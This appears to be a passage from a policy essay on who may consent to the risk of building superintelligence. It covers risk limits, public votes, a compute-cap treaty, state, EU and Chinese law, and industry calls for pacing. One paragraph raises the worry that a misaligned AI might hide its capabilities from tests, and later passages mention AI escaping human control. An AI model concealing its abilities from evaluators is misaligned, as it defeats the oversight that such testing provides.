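A fixed limit makes it harder for a company to rationalize a risk. Without one, executives who have spent billions of dollars on a model can decide after testing it that the remaining danger is tolerable. A regulator could also set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, which no company has the authority to do.

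The main difficulty is that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. Koessler and her co-authors also worry that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus unless specified safeguards are in place. Researchers can test whether a model can give this guidance, even if they can't say how many people would try to make the virus.

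One weakness of capability tests is that a model might hide what it can do. Amodei has said that if a company had a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for very powerful AI, everyone in Washington would know it. Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might conceal its intelligence.

The 2024 paper encourages companies to start setting risk limits themselves, although it calls regulators "the most legitimate actors" to do so. Since then, companies have mostly set the limits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the risks they would not tolerate. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to explain to regulators how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the companies still propose the criteria.

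The rule for cases where nobody can estimate the risk may matter more than the exact limit. A nuclear plant operator that told the regulator it had no idea how likely a meltdown was would not get a licence, but an AI company that has no idea how risky its system is can start training. Requiring developers to show that their risk is below one in 10,000 a year would probably amount to a ban for now, because no one knows how to show this for a superintelligence.

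A regulator also can't calculate the right limit from the evidence alone. It has to decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much companies should spend on safety, and what to do about uncertainty. Those are partly moral choices, and a legislature or a public vote has to give the regulator the right to make them.

### Votes, scientific consensus and public buy-in

Häggström wants an informed election campaign and the agreement of a solid majority of humanity. A national vote is practical, and Austria showed that the losing side may accept even a very close result. But a national vote gives foreigners no say. A worldwide vote would include them, but no institution could hold one today. About 642 million people voted in India's 2024 general election, the largest in history. A worldwide vote would have to reach more than five billion adults, some of whom live under governments that don't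 allow free elections.

Voting may also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. If a company finishes a new model every few months, a model could be obsolete before the campaign about it ends. Voters could instead set a standing rule, such as a limit on how much risk any company may impose. If even that takes too long, there is reason to slow the companies as well as to speed up the voting.

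Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that voters showed their unhappiness about AI in the US midterm elections, and that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. The new Congress will have the authority to pass AI laws. But people vote for a party for many reasons, and they were not asked what chance of extinction they would accept.

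The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it "safely and controllably" and the plan has "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

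Requiring both is sensible because the public might not want to live alongside a superintelligence even if scientists agreed that a method for controlling it works. The statement also puts the burden of proof on the developers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed it, says the proposal is "simply" to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might cause extinction.

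Russell also says that this is not a ban "in the usual sense". He is right that it could end, as the ban on selling a new drug ends when trials show it is safe and effective. But a drug regulator can approve a drug on sufficient evidence, without the broad scientific consensus that the statement requires. AI researchers disagree so much about the risk that the prohibition would last a long time, and perhaps forever if a large minority of scientists stayed unconvinced.

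The statement is also vague about who would judge whether its conditions had been met. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a referendum in every country or a favourable poll in one. After the Institute polled 2,000 American adults, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable."

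The prohibition would also need a clear boundary. The Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Companies improve their models one ability at a time, so a model might meet that definition before anyone agreed that it had.

### A treaty to stop

A prohibition in one country would leave companies elsewhere free to continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop companies everywhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They estimated that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple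 of years.

The treaty would ban companies from training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train, so the ban would rule out even another training run of that size. Companies could keep using existing models.

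Governments could check compliance because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make. Anyone with more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Researchers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer calculations, so the treaty would also ban some research. Members could impose sanctions on countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt a superintelligence project.

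Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would cost the industry money. It could also help authoritarian governments, which might misuse powers to track chips and question scientists. They believe racing is worse, and say governments routinely take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They also admit that the political will for a treaty didn't exist when they wrote.

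At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that ran the treaty. Kenya could join the treaty but would have no vote on the council. This is easier to accept while the council is restricting AI development, because the restrictions don't expose Kenyans to extinction, though they may deny them a cure that AI could have helped find. But the council could also raise the limits and allow superintelligence. Two governments would then accept the risk for everyone, and one of them, China's, doesn't hold competitive national elections. A fairer treaty would let any member demand a halt but require much wider agreement to end one.

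### What the law requires now

Three American states have passed laws for the most powerful AI models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

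These laws help outsiders find out what companies are doing, and the whistleblower protections may matter most, because a worried employee can reveal what a published framework leaves out. But none of the three lets the public refuse a risk. A company that openly tolerated a 5% chance of extinction and followed its published framework would seem to comply with all of them. The bill New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

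The federal government has asked for less. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

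The EU comes closer to having a power of refusal. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses a "systemic risk" and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can restrict such a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. Withdrawal would protect Europeans from a product that helped criminals attack their hospitals, but not from a superintelligence that escaped human control, because the company could still run the model in California.

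China's government can also block the public release of some AI systems. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, companies whose public chatbots could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials pay close attention to political content. The rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a company doesn't need permission under the rules to train a superintelligence in private. Chinese citizens also can't vote out the officials who make these decisions.

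### Companies that ask for limits

Many people inside the AI companies want stronger rules. In July 2026, their employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It began with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and its website now lists 1,171, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

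The letter's signatories ask for tools to slow AI development. They don't call for a slowdown or say who should decide when to use the tools. But these tools could give a public that voted to refuse superintelligence what it would need to enforce its decision, including a way to check that companies abroad had stopped.

Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of development. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises an Axios report, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

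Giving the government power to block a training run would greatly improve on current American law, because a body that answers to voters could refuse a risk before a company imposed it. But as AIAIAI.FYI describes this power, the government would have to step in to stop a company, so the company could presumably go ahead if officials did nothing. If a training run required a licence, the company could not start until officials approved it.

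The 90-day waiting period Amodei suggests is short for a public decision. The Cambridge review board spent four months studying one type of laboratory. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, though it has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Two weeks may be enough to find a technical fault, but it is too short to consult the public.

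Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, so people should ask how to build it as well as whether to. This fairly corrects anyone who treats a 10% risk as fixed. It also strengthens the case for involving the public early, since Hansson's main complaint about informed consent was that people can only accept or reject a finished proposal. If the risk depends on how AI is built, the public can have a say in those choices, though at present companies make most of them. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", but this leaves the judgement with Anthropic.

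### Are the companies trying to capture their regulator?

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. In September, he had already accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, "so you can form a cartel". The suspicion is reasonable, because the largest companies might gladly pay for rules that keep out smaller rivals. If audits and resident evaluators cost every company $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but only 0.1% for one with $20 billion.

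People who want more regulation distrust Amodei too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

The other leading companies seem to support much of what Amodei wants. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Support from large companies fits Sacks's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they are frightened and don't trust one another to slow down.

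Even if the companies' motives are bad, the danger may still be real. An established airline might support strict safety rules because they would ruin a cheaper rival, but passengers would still need safe planes. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, exempt small companies that can't build frontier models, and pay evaluators from public funds, but not a good reason to have no rules. Sacks's alternative, in which the leading companies agree among themselves how fast to develop AI, would give the public even less control over those companies.

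Following Sacks's suggestion may also be illegal, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can break antitrust law, and an adviser's encouragement doesn't protect them from a lawsuit. But he is right that any company may slow down by itself, and that a company doesn't need a new law to stop if it thinks superintelligence is too dangerous.

### Does "someone else will build it" excuse a developer?

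The companies usually answer that stopping alone would achieve nothing. The employees' letter says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Amodei goes further, arguing that a careful company can reduce the total risk by competing, because others copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers.

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is weak in its simple form. A pharmacist who knows that a customer wants poison to kill his wife must not sell it to him, even if the shop across the road would. By refusing, the pharmacist avoids helping to kill her, even if the customer then buys the poison from the other shop.

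Amodei's version is stronger because he thinks joining the race makes people safer. Suppose a careless rival would build superintelligence with a 10% chance of catastrophe if a careful company stayed out. If the careful company competes, it has a 50% chance of finishing first, and its superintelligence would carry a 5% risk. Competing then lowers the total risk from 10% to 7.5%.

But competing may leave both companies less time for safety work. If the careful company's risk rises to 8% and its rival's to 13%, the total risk is 10.5%, and everyone would have been slightly safer if the careful company had stayed out. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy works, but nobody can observe how fast its rivals would have moved without it. Anthropic also has billions of dollars at stake, so outsiders have good reason not to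 take its word.

Even if Amodei is right, his argument shows only that his company's involvement does more good than harm, not that the company may decide for everyone. If a developer's excuse for racing is that its competitors are racing, that excuse should also end when they stop. Such a developer should say publicly what agreement it would accept and help to make that agreement enforceable, as the employees' letter begins to do.

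Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. He cites the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, but also the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. So he would apparently still want to build it even if no rival existed, though perhaps more slowly. He would then need a justification other than competition to offer people who had not agreed to the risk.

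### When a rival government doesn't ask its people

A government might say that it can't risk consulting its citizens while China develops AI without consulting its own. This argument is stronger when the fear is that an authoritarian state will use AI to dominate other countries, since building powerful AI first may help prevent that. It is weaker when the fear is that nobody can control a superintelligence, because Americans gain nothing by being the first to build one they can't control.

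The Chinese government's choices don't change what the American government owes Americans. During the Second World War, the British Parliament kept sitting and could have removed Churchill, even though Germany had abolished free elections. Voters should hear about the threat from China before they decide whether to race. They might well choose to, but their government can't infer that just because the Chinese government didn't consult its own citizens.

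Asking the public for consent would take time. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU came about four months after the prime minister announced the date. If American companies stopped all work for that long, they might lose most of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated. But a government could pause only the largest training runs and let the companies continue with ordinary products and safety research. If officials had only weeks to respond to a rival, they could act first and ask afterwards, as governments sometimes do in emergencies. But the companies have planned superintelligence for years, so its arrival isn't a sudden emergency of that kind.

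People in China have a claim of their own. If an American company endangers a woman in Chengdu, it can't excuse itself by pointing out that her government wouldn't have asked her either. Most countries accept a similar principle in war, where an army may not attack civilians just because the enemy has done so.

A rival's refusal to cooperate is a better reason for a country to keep the ability to build AI than to build superintelligence. The country can also use that ability to bargain. Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while continuing to restrict advanced chip sales to it. He also welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is far from a treaty, but it shows that China is willing to discuss the danger.

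### The standards side by side

The table below compares the main standards and proposals. The last column shows whether each would let people change course before a catastrophe, since none could reverse extinction.

| Standard | Who decides? | What must companies disclose? | Do outsiders count? | Can the public refuse the risk? | Can people change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law and the market | Companies, then courts | Mainly what investors and customers need to know | Only if they can sue | No, only the product | Yes, if smaller accidents come first |
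| California, New York and Illinois laws | Companies | Safety plans and serious incidents, plus audits in Illinois | Not as decision-makers | No | Yes, but only companies or new laws can do it |
| Amodei's proposals | Companies, unless the government blocks them | Risk assessments and access for evaluators | Through talks between governments | Yes, through the government | Yes, between one model and the next |
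| Public risk limit | A regulator | Evidence that the risk is below the limit | If the limit covers harm abroad | Yes, through the regulator | Yes, by tightening the limit |
| National vote | One country's voters | Enough for an informed campaign | They have no vote | Yes, but only for companies in that country | Yes, by another vote |
| Majority of humanity | Most of the world's adults | Enough for an informed campaign everywhere | Yes, equally | Yes, but a minority cannot | Yes, by another vote |
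| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public, by an unspecified method | Enough to convince most scientists | Unclear | Yes | Yes, until someone builds superintelligence |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China at first | Where AI chips are and how companies use them | Yes, but without equal power | Only through governments | Yes, by changing the limits |

Governments could combine several of these standards. Voters or a legislature could choose a risk limit, a regulator could enforce it, and a treaty could extend it to other countries. Governments could use the Statement's requirement of scientific consensus as the test for lifting a ban, while the public decided separately whether it wanted superintelligence at all.

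American practice falls well short of any such combination. Companies disclose more than they did a few years ago, but no one outside them has to approve a training run, and no public body has said what chance of extinction is too high. The United States could correct both failures without waiting for a worldwide vote. Congress could require a licence for the largest training runs and refuse one unless the developer showed that the risk was below a published limit. The risk assessment could count deaths abroad the same as deaths in the United States.

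A licence would not amount to consent, and Kenyans would still depend on American officials to protect them. A licence would also do little to restrain companies in other countries, so the United States would still need a treaty. But an American company's own belief that the risk was worth taking would no longer be enough to let it impose that risk.
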